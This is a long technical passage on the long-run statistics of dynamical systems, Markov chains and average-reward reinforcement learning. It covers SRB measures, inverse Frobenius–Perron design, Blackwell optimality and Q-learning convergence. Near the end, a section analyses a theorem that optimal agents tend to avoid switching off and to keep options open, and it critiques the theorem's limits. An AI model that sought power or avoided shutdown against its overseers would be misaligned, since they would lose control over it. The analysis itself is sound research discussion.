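Outside Axiom A, a measure can have some of the four properties without the others. Young's general definition of an SRB measure requires the first property and a positive Lyapunov exponent, which means that some nearby states separate exponentially fast in the long run. An SRB measure that is ergodic and has no zero exponents is also a physical measure, but one with a zero exponent may not be. Some papers use "SRB measure" and "physical measure" as synonyms, which Young warns against.

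A physical measure can also fail to be SRB. Her example is the figure-eight attractor, in which two loops leave a single saddle point p and return to it. Nearby trajectories follow the loops and come closer to p on each pass, so they stay near it longer each time, as they do near the saddle points in Bowen's eye. Because p is the only saddle point here, the share of time spent near it tends to 100%, and the physical measure puts all its mass on p. According to Climenhaga and colleagues, this measure gives the long-run averages from every starting point except the two resting points inside the loops. It is not an SRB measure, because a measure concentrated on a single point has no density along the stretching direction.

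The trajectory never settles at p. It keeps leaving, though less and less often, just as the guard kept leaving his desk for the distant gate. A physical measure concentrated at one point therefore doesn't show that the system comes to rest there.

A system can have a physical measure without being chaotic, or even without continuing to move. Young remarks in the survey that physical measures "do not distinguish between chaotic attractors and simple equilibria". For example, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley has a physical measure with all its mass on the lowest point. The existence of well-defined long-run statistics is therefore not evidence that a long-run target is better than a region target. That choice depends on the distribution itself and on how the system moves within it.

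Biswal, Elamvazhuthi and Berman (2020), in *Stabilization of Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems to Target Measures Using Stochastic Feedback Laws*, study how to steer a system to a target distribution. The classical problem of steering it to one state is the special case in which that distribution is a point mass.

### Which systems have them

Proving that a particular system has an SRB measure is hard. In 2002 Young reported proofs for Axiom A attractors, several classes of systems with weaker stretching and contraction, and some Hénon maps. A Hénon map takes each point (x, y) of the plane to (1 − ax² + y, bx). Michael Benedicks and Young proved that, for each small enough positive b, the map has an SRB measure for a set of values of a with positive length. Qiudong Wang and Young later extended the method to other strongly contracting systems with one direction of instability, including a model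 of a particle moving around a circle under periodic kicks.

The survey also covers a case where no SRB measure exists. Huyi Hu and Young studied maps of a surface that stretch in one direction everywhere except at a single fixed point, where the stretching factor is exactly 1. Because of this exception, the share of time spent near the fixed point tends to 100% from almost every starting point.

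Small changes to a rule can matter just as much. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.83, almost every orbit approaches a cycle of three states and spends a third of its time near each. Young cites proofs that parameter values with an attracting cycle exist arbitrarily close to any value of this parameter, although the values with a smooth invariant density still make up a set of positive length. Almost every value is of one kind or the other, but we may not be able to tell which if we measure the parameter with any error.

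Several results from 2025 and 2026 extend the list:

| Work | Systems covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Physical measures for asymptotically sectional expanding flows in higher co-dimensions* (2025) | A class of continuous-time systems | A measure that is both physical and SRB exists |
| *Discontinuity of Lyapunov exponents vs Entropy for smooth surface diffeomorphisms* (2026) | Infinitely smooth, invertible maps of a surface | Reports a proof of Marcelo Viana's conjecture: positive exponents on a set of starts with positive area imply an SRB measure |
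| *SRB Measures for C^{1+Dini} Diffeomorphisms* (2026) | Certain attractors of maps with a weaker form of smoothness than usual | SRB measures exist, with counterexamples for maps whose derivative is merely continuous |

*Physical measures for partially hyperbolic systems with u-definite subbundles* (Cao and Mi, 2026) proves the broadest of the new existence results. In a partially hyperbolic system, some directions always stretch, some always shrink, and the central directions in between may do either. Cao and Mi divide the central directions into blocks and consider every ergodic distribution that is smooth along the directions that always stretch, since these are the natural candidates for physical measures. They assume that, for each candidate, the exponents within a block are all positive or all negative, though the sign may differ between candidates and between blocks. Under this condition,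 the attractor has finitely many ergodic SRB measures with no zero exponents. For almost every start that it attracts, one of these measures gives the time averages, and which one depends on the start.

Two counterexamples in the paper show why the signs matter. The first combines a chaotic system with a dial whose reading never changes during a run. Almost every run has a time average, but each long-run distribution describes only runs with the same dial reading. The starting states that share a reading have zero volume, so the system has no physical measure. The second counterexample uses Bowen's eye, which also has no physical measure.

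For most systems outside these classes, the evidence is numerical. Young observed in a 1997 lecture that plots of trajectories from arbitrary starting points near an attractor tend to look very much alike, as one would expect if an SRB measure governed them all. This is reasonable evidence for practical purposes, but as the doubling blocks show, comparing two long runs would miss a swing that takes longer than either of them.

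### Designing the statistics

So far the rule has come first and the distribution second. A designer has the opposite problem, which is to find a rule that produces a given distribution. On a line, there is a simple recipe. The tent map T takes u to 2u if u is below 1/2 and to 2 − 2u otherwise, and it preserves the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the target, so that F(x) is the desired share of time below x, and suppose that F is continuous and strictly increasing. Then the map

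F⁻¹∘T∘F

preserves the target. If x has the target distribution, F(x) is uniform. Applying T keeps it uniform, and F⁻¹ turns it back into the target. The tent map is also ergodic, so almost every start has the desired shares.

The logistic map is an example. If u = F(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x, then x = sin²(πu/2), so 4x(1 − x) = sin²(πu), which is the value the recipe produces.

The same recipe gives a deterministic version of the machine that runs 75% of the time. Let the machine's condition be a number x between 0 and 1, and let it run whenever x is below 1/2. A target density of 1.5 below 1/2 and 0.5 above it gives the right share, and the recipe produces this rule:

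| Present x | Next x |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 2x |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 6x − 1 |
| 1/3 to 5/12 | 3 − 6x |
| 5/12 to 1/2 | 4/3 − 2x |
| 1/2 to 1 | 2(1 − x)/3 |

From any x above 1/2, the next x is at most 1/3, so every repair lasts exactly one step. A running spell lasts three steps on average. Repairs on the random machine, which also ran 75% of the time, lasted 3 hours and 20 minutes on average.

A designer who simulates such a map has to watch for exceptional starting points. On an ordinary computer, each step of the tent map removes one binary digit from the stored number, so after about fifty steps the orbit reaches 0 and stays there. Every number the computer can store is in the zero-length set of starting points that "almost every" excludes.

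Engineers call this design task the inverse Frobenius–Perron problem. The Frobenius–Perron operator turns the density of states at one step into the density at the next, as in the calculation for the logistic map. The inverse problem is to find a map whose operator leaves a chosen density unchanged. Erik Bollt, an applied mathematician, added the requirement that the new system stay close to an existing one. In *Controlling Chaos and the Inverse Frobenius–Perron Problem* (2000), he reduced the question of whether such a system exists to whether a hyperplane meets a box. Roughly, keeping a distribution unchanged imposes linear equations on the transition probabilities, each of which must lie between 0 and 1. Bollt, di Bernardo and colleagues (2026), in *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt*, call this a particularly striking contribution and note that he connected it to controlling chaos and to communication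 with chaotic signals. His method is open-loop, meaning it changes the rule without measuring the state and correcting it as the system runs.

Many maps can have the same invariant distribution. Pingel, Schmelcher and Diakonos, in *General theory and examples of the inverse Frobenius-Perron problem*, found the general solution among fully chaotic maps with a single peak. *A Stochastic Approach to the Construction of One-Dimensional Chaotic Maps* concludes that fixing the invariant distribution is a relatively weak constraint. Rogers, Shorten and Heffernan (2004), in *Synthesizing Chaotic Maps with Prescribed Invariant Densities*, build maps with any piecewise-constant density and also choose their mixing properties, which describe how the system forgets its initial state.

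*Solutions of the Multivariate Inverse Frobenius–Perron Problem* (2021) shows that, in several dimensions, every solution has a form like the recipe above, with T replaced by some map that preserves the uniform distribution. The identity map is a valid but useless choice, because it preserves every distribution but keeps each run at its starting state. A designer therefore has to check that the target is ergodic under the new rule as well as invariant. The survey *The inverse Frobenius-Perron problem*, by McDonald, van Wyk and Chen, has worked examples of maps for particular densities.

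### Small changes to an existing system

Often a designer can only adjust a system slightly. A system has linear response if a small change in its rule produces a roughly proportional change in its long-run averages. Galatolo and Pollicott (2016), in *Controlling the statistical properties of expanding maps*, ask which small change in the rule produces a desired small change in the density. For smooth maps that stretch the circle everywhere, they prove that any sufficiently smooth first-order change in the density can be achieved in infinitely many ways, and that one can look for the smallest adjustment among them.

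They solve the problem completely for the doubling map, which takes x to 2x on a circle of length 1 and spreads its time evenly. Suppose that we want the density to become 1 + δ cos(2πx) for a small δ, so that the system spends more time near 0 and less near 1/2. Replacing 2x with

2x − δ sin(4πx)/(2π)

has this effect, up to errors of order δ². The adjustment reduces the stretching at 0 and 1/2, the two states that lead to 0, so orbits bunch up more when they arrive there. With δ = 0.1, it moves the next state by at most 1.6% of the circle, and the share of time in the half of the circle centred on 0 rises from 50% to about 53%.

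In *Optimal linear responses for Markov chains and stochastically perturbed dynamical systems*, Antown, Dragičević and Froyland (2018) find the small changes to a finite Markov chain that most affect its equilibrium distribution, a chosen average or its speed of convergence. For the manager's machine, cutting the hourly breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.09 raises the running share from 75% to 76.9%, whereas raising the repair probability from 0.3 to 0.31 raises it only to 75.6%. A better bearing therefore increases the running share about three times as much as an equal improvement in the repair crew.

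Froyland and Phalempin (2025), in *Optimal linear response for Anosov diffeomorphisms*, solve the corresponding problem for a class of chaotic maps on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. They prove that, except in degenerate cases, exactly one adjustment of a given size raises the average of a chosen quantity under the SRB measure fastest, and they show how to compute it. Their first example is Arnold's cat map, which takes (x, y) to (2x + y, x + y) on the torus and whose typical orbits cover the surface evenly. The adjustment concentrates the SRB measure around the fixed point at the origin. In a second example, for a different map, it concentrates the measure around a cycle of two states. The fixed point and the cycle remain unstable, so typical orbits spend more time near them without settling there. *Optimal Response for Hyperbolic Systems by the fast adjoint response method*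 (2025) develops another numerical method for similar systems.

All this depends on the long-run averages changing smoothly with the rule. A designer can't rely on that in the logistic family, where parameter values that give attracting cycles lie arbitrarily close to ones that give chaos.

### Recurrent classes in Markov chains

A Markov chain with finitely many states is much simpler. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain can't leave and in which every state can reach every other. Every finite chain has at least one such class, and each class has exactly one stationary distribution. Once the chain enters a class, its time averages converge with probability 1 to the averages under that distribution, whichever state it entered by. Convergence can still fail on a set of runs with total probability zero, but no starting states like 3/4 need to be excluded.

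The remaining check is to count the recurrent classes. Suppose that an inspector scraps 10% of new machines and puts the others into service, where they run 75% of the time. The scrapped state is one recurrent class, and the running and repair states form another. A new machine's long-run share of time running is therefore 75% with probability 0.9 and 0% with probability 0.1. The average over many machines is 67.5%, which, as with the supplier's mixed batch, is not the long-run share of any single machine.

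Any mixture of the two classes' distributions is also stationary, so when a computer solves the equations for a stationary distribution and returns one answer, that answer may be an arbitrary mixture. Drawing the possible moves as arrows and finding the classes first is safer.

A class can also have a period. The strictly alternating machine from the earlier example has a time average of one half. But if it starts out running, the probability that it is running at step t is 1 at even steps and 0 at odd steps, so it never converges to 1/2. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a positive probability of staying in the same state typically breaks the cycle. Convergence can still be slow. If the machine repeats its present state with probability 0.01, the probability of finding it running still swings between about 43% and 57% after 100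 steps.

Papers differ in what they mean by "ergodic". Baumann and colleagues use it for an aperiodic chain in which every state can reach every other. The alternating machine isn't ergodic in that sense because it is periodic, but its stationary distribution is ergodic in Birkhoff's sense because it isn't a mixture of other stationary distributions.

In an MDP, the recurrent classes depend on the policy. The MDP is unichain if every deterministic stationary policy, one that always picks the same action in the same state, has a single recurrent class, possibly along with states that the system eventually leaves for good. Otherwise it is multichain. The earlier machine with a gentle and a hard setting is unichain, because breakdowns and repairs move it back and forth between its two states at either setting. A robot that can stay in its present room or cross to the other one is multichain.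 Under the policy "always cross", the two rooms form one recurrent class and the robot spends half its time in each. Under "always stay", each room is its own class, so the robot spends all its time in the room where it starts.

For a single policy, a computer can find the classes quickly, even with many states. Checking every policy is harder. Twenty states with two actions each give more than a million deterministic policies, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. But checking them all is often unnecessary. Baumann and colleagues argue that it is enough for the best policy to be unique and to have a single class that the agent can reach from every state.

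A chain with infinitely many states may have no stationary distribution. Shafiei, Shorten and Mareček (2026), in *Shaping of invariant measures of iterated function systems*, give the example of a number that halves with probability p at each step and otherwise grows by 1. For any positive p, it has a unique stationary distribution with mean 2(1 − p)/p. The mean is 18 when p is 0.1 and 198 when p is 0.01. When p is 0, the number grows forever and has no stationary distribution.

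Shafiei and colleagues study how to choose such probabilities so that the long-run distribution comes as close as possible to a target. Before comparing the two, they require that the long-run distribution exist, be unique and attract every starting distribution. That is a good standard for a system with noise. It is too strict for a chaotic deterministic map, which always has exceptional starts, and for a periodic chain whose goal concerns only time averages. A reader with a particular system can adapt it as follows:

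1. Check whether the rule changes over time. If it repeats daily or weekly, add the time of day or week to the state. If it changes without repeating, the time average may not exist, as with the doubling blocks.
2. Check that an invariant distribution exists. With finitely many states, a fixed Markov chain always has one. So does a continuous rule on a closed and bounded set of states. If the state can grow without limit, look for a force that brings it back.
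3. Count the candidates. For a finite chain, list the recurrent classes. For a chaotic system, expect infinitely many invariant distributions and name the one that the goal refers to.
4. State which starts it covers, and whether "almost every" refers to volume or to the invariant distribution itself. If there are several recurrent classes or physical measures, work out which starts lead to each, or with what probability.
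5. If the goal concerns the probability of a state at a given moment, rule out periodic behaviour. A goal about time averages doesn't need this step.
6. Change the parameters by about as much as they might drift in practice and see whether the distribution changes a little or a lot.
7. Look at where the distribution puts its mass. If nearly all of it lies in one small region, check whether the system stays there, like the ball in the valley, or keeps leaving, like a trajectory on the figure-eight. In the first case, a region target describes the system just as well.

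## Stating the goal as a long-run average reward

In the earlier example of the gentle and hard settings, comparing the policies' average rewards one by one was enough to find the best policy. This soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows, so the usual method is to calculate how much each state is worth.

Suppose a machine can keep running after it wears out. While it is good, each step earns 10 and the machine wears out with probability 0.2. When it is worn, the operator can run it, which earns 4 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which costs 2 and makes it good by the next step.

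### Gain, bias and the optimality equation

Suppose the operator repairs the machine whenever it is worn. The machine stays good for five steps on average and a repair takes one, so it is good 5/6 of the time and worn 1/6 of the time. The gain, or long-run average reward per step, is 10 × 5/6 − 2 × 1/6 = 8. If she never repairs the machine, it eventually wears out and earns 4 per step from then on, so the gain is 4.

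Under either policy the gain is the same from both starting states, but a good machine is still the better one to start with. The bias measures this head start. It is the expected total of the rewards after subtracting the gain from each:

h(s) = E[Σ (Rₜ − g)], starting from state s.

If the chain is periodic, this sum may oscillate instead of converging, so we use the long-run average of its partial sums. Under the repairing policy, a worn machine costs 2 in the first step and then behaves like a good machine that started one step late. Its bias is 10 lower than a good machine's because it loses the 2 and one step's gain of 8.

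To find the best policy, let V_T(s) be the highest expected total reward over T steps from state s. With one more step to go, the agent picks the action with the best sum of immediate reward and expected later value:

V_{T+1}(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_T(s′)].

Over a long horizon, each extra step adds about g, and the starting state contributes a fixed amount. So we can try V_T(s) = Tg + h(s). Substituting this and cancelling Tg from both sides gives the average-reward optimality equation:

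g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

This form requires the best possible gain to be the same from every state. In any solution, g is then that gain. Under any policy, the expected reward at each step is at most g plus the present h minus the expected next h. Adding these bounds over T steps cancels every h except the first and last, and dividing by T makes those two negligible as T grows. So no policy can average more than g, and a policy that always picks a maximizing action achieves it.

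Only differences in h matter, so for the machine we can set h(worn) = 0 and write h for h(good). The two equations are

g + h = 10 + 0.8h and g = max(4, h − 2).

If repairing is best, g = h − 2, which gives h = 10 and g = 8. This is consistent, because repairing is then worth 8 and running the worn machine is worth only 4. If running the worn machine were best, g would be 4 and h would be 30, but then repairing would be worth 28, which contradicts the assumption that running is best.

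### Discounting and Blackwell optimality

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the most common criterion is the discounted sum of rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

A discounting operator may leave the machine worn. Repairing it costs her 6 now, because she pays 2 and forgoes 4, and gives her a good machine at the next step. If she never repairs it again, a good machine is worth D = 6 + 0.8γD more than a worn one, so D = 6/(1 − 0.8γ). Repairing is worthwhile if γD is more than 6, which means γ must be above 5/9. At γ = 0.5, a worn machine is worth 8 if she never repairs it and 6.9 if she always does. At γ = 0.9, the figures are 40 and 71.5.

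*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example with a higher threshold. An agent chooses between a printer loop that averages a reward of 1 per step and a mail loop that averages 2. A discounting agent picks the printer loop if its discount factor γ is below about 0.803.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the argument. For any two stationary policies, the difference in discounted value is a ratio of polynomials in γ. For a worn machine, repairing minus never repairing comes to

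(10.8γ − 6) / ((1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)),

which is zero only at γ = 5/9. Such a ratio is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points, and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Beyond the last crossing point, the ranking no longer changes, so whichever policy is best there stays best. For the machine, that policy is to repair.

Blackwell-optimal policies also have the highest gain. For γ near 1, the discounted value of a policy is approximately

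g/(1 − γ) + h(s).

For a good machine with repairs at γ = 0.99, this gives 800 + 1.67, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so a policy with a higher gain eventually has the higher value, regardless of its bias.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that when the discount factor γ is above some threshold, every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Anyone who knows the threshold can therefore solve an average-reward problem with standard discounted methods. But the threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the known bounds for two-player games, which include MDPs as a special case. It cites examples with random transitions where 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold grows like 2^(n/3) for n states, so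 adding 30 states multiplies it by about a thousand. The running time of discounted algorithms also grows with 1/(1 − γ).

### Delay without cost

An operator can waste any finite stretch of time without changing the gain. She could run the worn machine for a million steps, then repair it and keep repairing it promptly, and still have a gain of 8. Each step of delay loses her 4 in reward compared with prompt repair, or 4 million in total. But if she puts off the repair at every step because one more step doesn't change the gain, she never repairs the machine, and her gain falls by half, to 4.

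The problem is worse for tasks that end. Designers often model the end as a state that gives zero reward forever. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that every policy then has a gain of zero, so the gain can't distinguish them.

The first remedy is bias optimality, which picks the policy with the highest bias among those with the highest gain. The bias counts the 4 million, so it rules out the delay. Arthur Veinott extended this in 1969 to a sequence of criteria, one for each n = −1, 0, 1 and so on. A policy π* meets criterion n if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

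lim (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ [V_γ(π*) − V_γ(π)] ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

With n = −1, the factor 1 − γ removes everything except the difference in gain. With n = 0 and equal gains, only the difference in bias remains. Each later criterion breaks ties that the earlier ones leave.

| Criterion | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Gain (n = −1) | The long-run average |
| Bias (n = 0) | The total of finite gains and losses |
| n = 1 | The timing of those gains and losses when the totals are equal |
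| Blackwell (every n) | Every difference that matters for discount factors near 1 |

Dewanto and Gallagher give an example in which two routes to the same final state both earn 2 in total. The routes have equal gains and biases, and only the n = 1 criterion separates them. Veinott showed that n never needs to exceed the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues lower this bound to roughly the square root of the number of states when the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size.

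*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to models that reason before answering. There, a Blackwell-optimal policy gives the shortest responses among the policies that succeed most often.

These finer criteria are harder to learn from data. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, compare a policy that has a gain of 2 and a head start with one that has a gain of 2 + θ. If θ is exactly zero, the head start decides between them, but no finite amount of data can show that it is. Their algorithm treats near-ties as ties and tightens the tolerance as data accumulate, so its probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero. But it can stop and guarantee its answer at a chosen confidence level only if exactly one policy has a gain and bias that solve the optimality equations. The same condition applies whether the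 agent wants the best gain, the best bias or a Blackwell-optimal policy.

None of these criteria limits how badly a particular hundred steps can go, so a manager who cares about that still needs a condition on finite stretches of time.

### Whether to discount a task that never ends

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue against discounting in continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can use a table that lists an action for each state. In large problems, however, the agent has to use a compact rule, often a neural network, that cannot represent every policy, so there may be no representable policy that is best in every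 state.

For example, suppose that wet and dry days alternate and a vending machine can stock only one product. Umbrellas earn 10 on wet days, ice cream earns 12 on dry days, and neither earns anything otherwise. At γ = 0.5, umbrellas are worth more starting on a wet day (13.3 against 8) and ice cream is worth more starting on a dry day (16 against 6.7), so neither product is better from both starting days. By average reward, ice cream is better, with 6 a day against 5 for umbrellas.

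One can get a single number from discounted values by weighting the states. Naik and colleagues object to weighting them by how likely the agent is to start there, because that favours the early part of a life that never ends. If the weights are instead the shares of time the policy spends in each state, the result is always g/(1 − γ). The discount factor then rescales every policy's score equally and has no effect on the ranking. The repair machine at γ = 0.5 shows how much the weights matter:

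| Policy | Value when good | Value when worn | Weighted by time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 17.8 | 6.9 | 16 |
| Never repair | 18.0 | 8.0 | 8 |

Never repairing the machine has the higher discounted value in both states, but the machine then ends up spending all its time in the worse one. An agent that picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state therefore doesn't maximize the long-run average reward, although maximizing a suitable average of the discounted values would.

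Raising γ towards 1 would fix this in principle, but Naik and colleagues argue that most algorithms for learning discounted values become unstable near 1, and that the designer doesn't know the threshold in advance. Several later papers agree. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021) concludes that discounting likely has no role in defining the problem, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the case against discounting for continuing tasks. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that researchers usually train agents on the discounted sum but judge them by total or average reward.

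Dewanto and Gallagher also favour average reward, but they set out the case for discounting. Sometimes the discount factor represents something real, such as an interest rate or a probability 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. Even when it doesn't, discounting has practical advantages. The theory works whether or not the problem divides into separate recurrent classes, the estimates are less noisy, and a discount factor above the Blackwell threshold also accounts for early rewards that the gain leaves out. But if γ is too close to 1, rounding errors can hide those early rewards.

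With a fixed distribution over starting states, the discounted sum is a single number that a designer can maximize, even with a restricted set of policies, so the title of Naik and colleagues' paper goes too far. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines the discounted sum this way and notes that, unlike the average, it depends on where the agent starts. Naik and colleagues' underlying objection is that the discounted sum is the wrong number to maximize for a task without an end, and they are right for a goal such as "running 90% of the time". That goal doesn't specify a discount factor, so a designer who uses one should treat it as part of the algorithm and check the resulting average separately.

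### Computing the best policy

Value iteration applies the equation for V_T repeatedly, starting from zero. For the repair machine it gives:

| Steps to go | V(good) | V(worn) | Difference | Increase in V(good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 8 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 26.64 | 16.8 | 9.84 | 7.84 |
| 4 | 34.67 | 24.64 | 10.03 | 8.03 |

The values grow forever, but the difference between them approaches the bias gap of 10, and their increase per round approaches the gain of 8. Relative value iteration subtracts the value of a reference state from every value after each round, which keeps the numbers bounded and leaves their differences unchanged.

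The usual proof of convergence fails here. With discounting, each update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of guesses closer together by at least a factor of γ, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any start. Without discounting, adding 5 to every guess adds 5 to every result, so the original and shifted guesses stay as far apart as before, however one measures distance.

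We can ignore such shifts by measuring error with the span, the largest entry minus the smallest. In the table, the error in the difference shrinks to a fifth at each step from the second row on. But the span doesn't always shrink. If a machine strictly alternates between two states, each update reverses the difference between their values, apart from a constant, so the difference can oscillate forever. The standard fix, as before, is to add a fixed probability of staying in the current state, which breaks the cycle. The resulting "lazy" model has the same stationary distribution and best policy.

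*Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) proves that the span of the error shrinks geometrically if there is only one optimal policy and it has a single recurrent class. Earlier worst-case results had suggested that convergence without discounting could only be slower. For a periodic chain such as the alternating machine, the geometric factor would have to be 1, which doesn't guarantee any shrinking, so the lazy version is still needed.

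### Learning it from experience

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn from the transitions it observes. Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) of how much each action is worth in each state. In the average-reward version, after taking action a in state s, receiving reward R and arriving in s′, the agent computes an error

δ = R − ĝ + max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a),

where ĝ is its estimate of the gain, and then moves Q(s, a) a small fraction of the way in the direction of δ. Relative-value (RVI) Q-learning, by Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar, calculates ĝ from the table itself, for instance as the Q-value of one reference pair. Differential Q-learning, by Wan, Naik and Sutton, stores ĝ as a separate number and adjusts it by a fraction of the same error.

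The average error can show how far off the agent's estimate of the gain is. Suppose the agent has the right values for the repair machine, 10 for good and 0 for worn, but thinks the gain is 7 when it is 8. If a good machine stays good, the error is 10 − 7 + 10 − 10 = 3. If it wears out, the error is 10 − 7 + 0 − 10 = −7. The average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1, which is how much the estimate falls short of the true gain. Repairing a worn machine also gives an error of 1.

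*Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) proves that a general form of RVI Q-learning converges with probability 1 in weakly communicating problems. In such problems, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The optimality equation may have solutions that differ by more than a constant. The algorithm approaches the set of solutions, and with suitable step sizes it settles on one of them, which can vary from run to run. The proof relies on a companion paper by the same team that repaired gaps in earlier stability arguments, including some in work by Wan, Naik and Sutton.

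Convergence proofs of this kind don't show how much data the agent needs. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for problems with a state that the agent can reach from every state under every deterministic stationary policy. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows like ε⁻², so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Earlier bounds for unichain problems grew like ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁹, so halving the error multiplied them by 64 and 512.

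Their method makes the model lazy and measures error in a way that accounts for several steps ahead, so that every update is a contraction. The guaranteed rate depends on K, the longest expected time to reach the special state, and can be very slow. For the repair machine, with "worn" as that state, K is 6, and the formula guarantees only that each update reduces the error to 0.9996 of its previous size. Once repair is the chosen action in the lazy calculation, each update actually reduces the error in the difference to 0.4 of its previous size. The bound therefore shows how the amount of data needed grows with accuracy, but it would be a poor estimate of that amount.

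Evaluating a fixed policy has the same difficulty. In *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) use two independent runs at once to find the one solution whose average over time is zero. The data requirement grows with the square, rather than the fourth power, of a number that measures how ill-conditioned the problem is, as in the discounted case. A more practical problem is that the standard method can become unstable if its steps are too large. In *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, Kim, Cho and Laber (2025) shrink each step automatically, with no significant extra computation.

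### When the gain depends on the start

In multichain problems, the best gain can differ between states. Suppose the operator first has to choose between two sites that she can never leave. One has the repair machine, with a gain of 8, and the other has a machine that averages 5 but comes with a bonus of 1,000. No single g fits both sites, so the theory uses two nested equations:

g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

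g(s) + h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)],

where the second maximum covers only the actions that achieve the first. At the fork, the first equation selects the site with the gain of 8 before the bonus can count. The second then determines what to do there.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) presents algorithms that learn in the general case without converting it into a discounted problem. The agent needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The basic algorithm divides the states into groups within which the agent can move freely, runs RVI Q-learning in each, and learns separately whether to stay in a group or move on. It converges to the best gain from every state, but can perform poorly early on, so a second version also aims for a nearly optimal bias. Learning may require several runs, since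 the agent can enter one group and never reach the others in a single run.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, also face the problem that a tiny change in a policy can make the gain jump. Suppose the repair machine also has a button that permanently wrecks it. A policy that never presses the button can have a gain of 8, but one that presses it with probability one in a billion at each step has a gain of 0. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, avoid the jump by searching only among policies that give every action a positive probability. They prove that their method comes close to the best of those policies. In the button example, however, all of them have a gain of 0, so the guarantee doesn't help.

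### Which long-run patterns an optimal agent can reach

The possible long-run patterns depend only on the dynamics, even though changing the rewards can change the best policy. Turner, Smith and colleagues use this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) to study what optimal agents have in common. A recurrent state distribution is the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state from a given start. If rewards depend only on the state, the gain is the average reward under that distribution. When γ is close enough to 1, an optimal policy must therefore lead to a reachable distribution with the highest average reward, and earlier rewards matter only for breaking ties.

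For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off permanently or walk through a hall to one of three rooms, where it can stay forever. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the off state and the three rooms, and the off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy goes to a room instead of switching off.

The general theorem compares two sets of reachable distributions. If swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and no other useful distribution overlaps with either, then ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" means at least half of the versions obtained by reassigning the same rewards to different states. So the agent tends to keep more long-run options open. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over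 many reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, and the hall's power approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

The theorem assumes a finite MDP, an agent that observes the full state, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They add that randomly generated MDPs are unlikely to have the required symmetry, though many structured environments do. The result for γ near 1 concerns where the agent ends up, and the agent may pass through less powerful states on the way.

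The most serious limitation is that "most" refers to a count of possible reward assignments, and designers don't assign rewards to states at random. Someone who wants the agent to switch off can give that state the highest reward, and the 18 other assignments are then irrelevant. The count also depends on how finely the model divides the states. If it distinguished three off states that the agent could choose between, there would be as many ways to be off as rooms, and the majority for the rooms would disappear. The theorem is good evidence that a carelessly chosen reward can favour staying on, but it doesn't give the probability that a trained system will do so.

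State rewards have the same limitation as the fixed description lengths discussed earlier. They can't make an even split of time between two of the rooms the only optimal pattern, because an agent that is free to stay in the better room does at least as well by staying there.

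## Stating the goal as a target distribution over states

A designer who wants a robot to divide its time evenly between two rooms can state that division as the goal, instead of searching for a reward that produces it. The goal is then a distribution over states, or a set of bounds on some of its probabilities. Before choosing a target, the designer needs to know which distributions the system can produce. For a finite MDP, a short list of linear equations describes them.

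### Occupancies as flows

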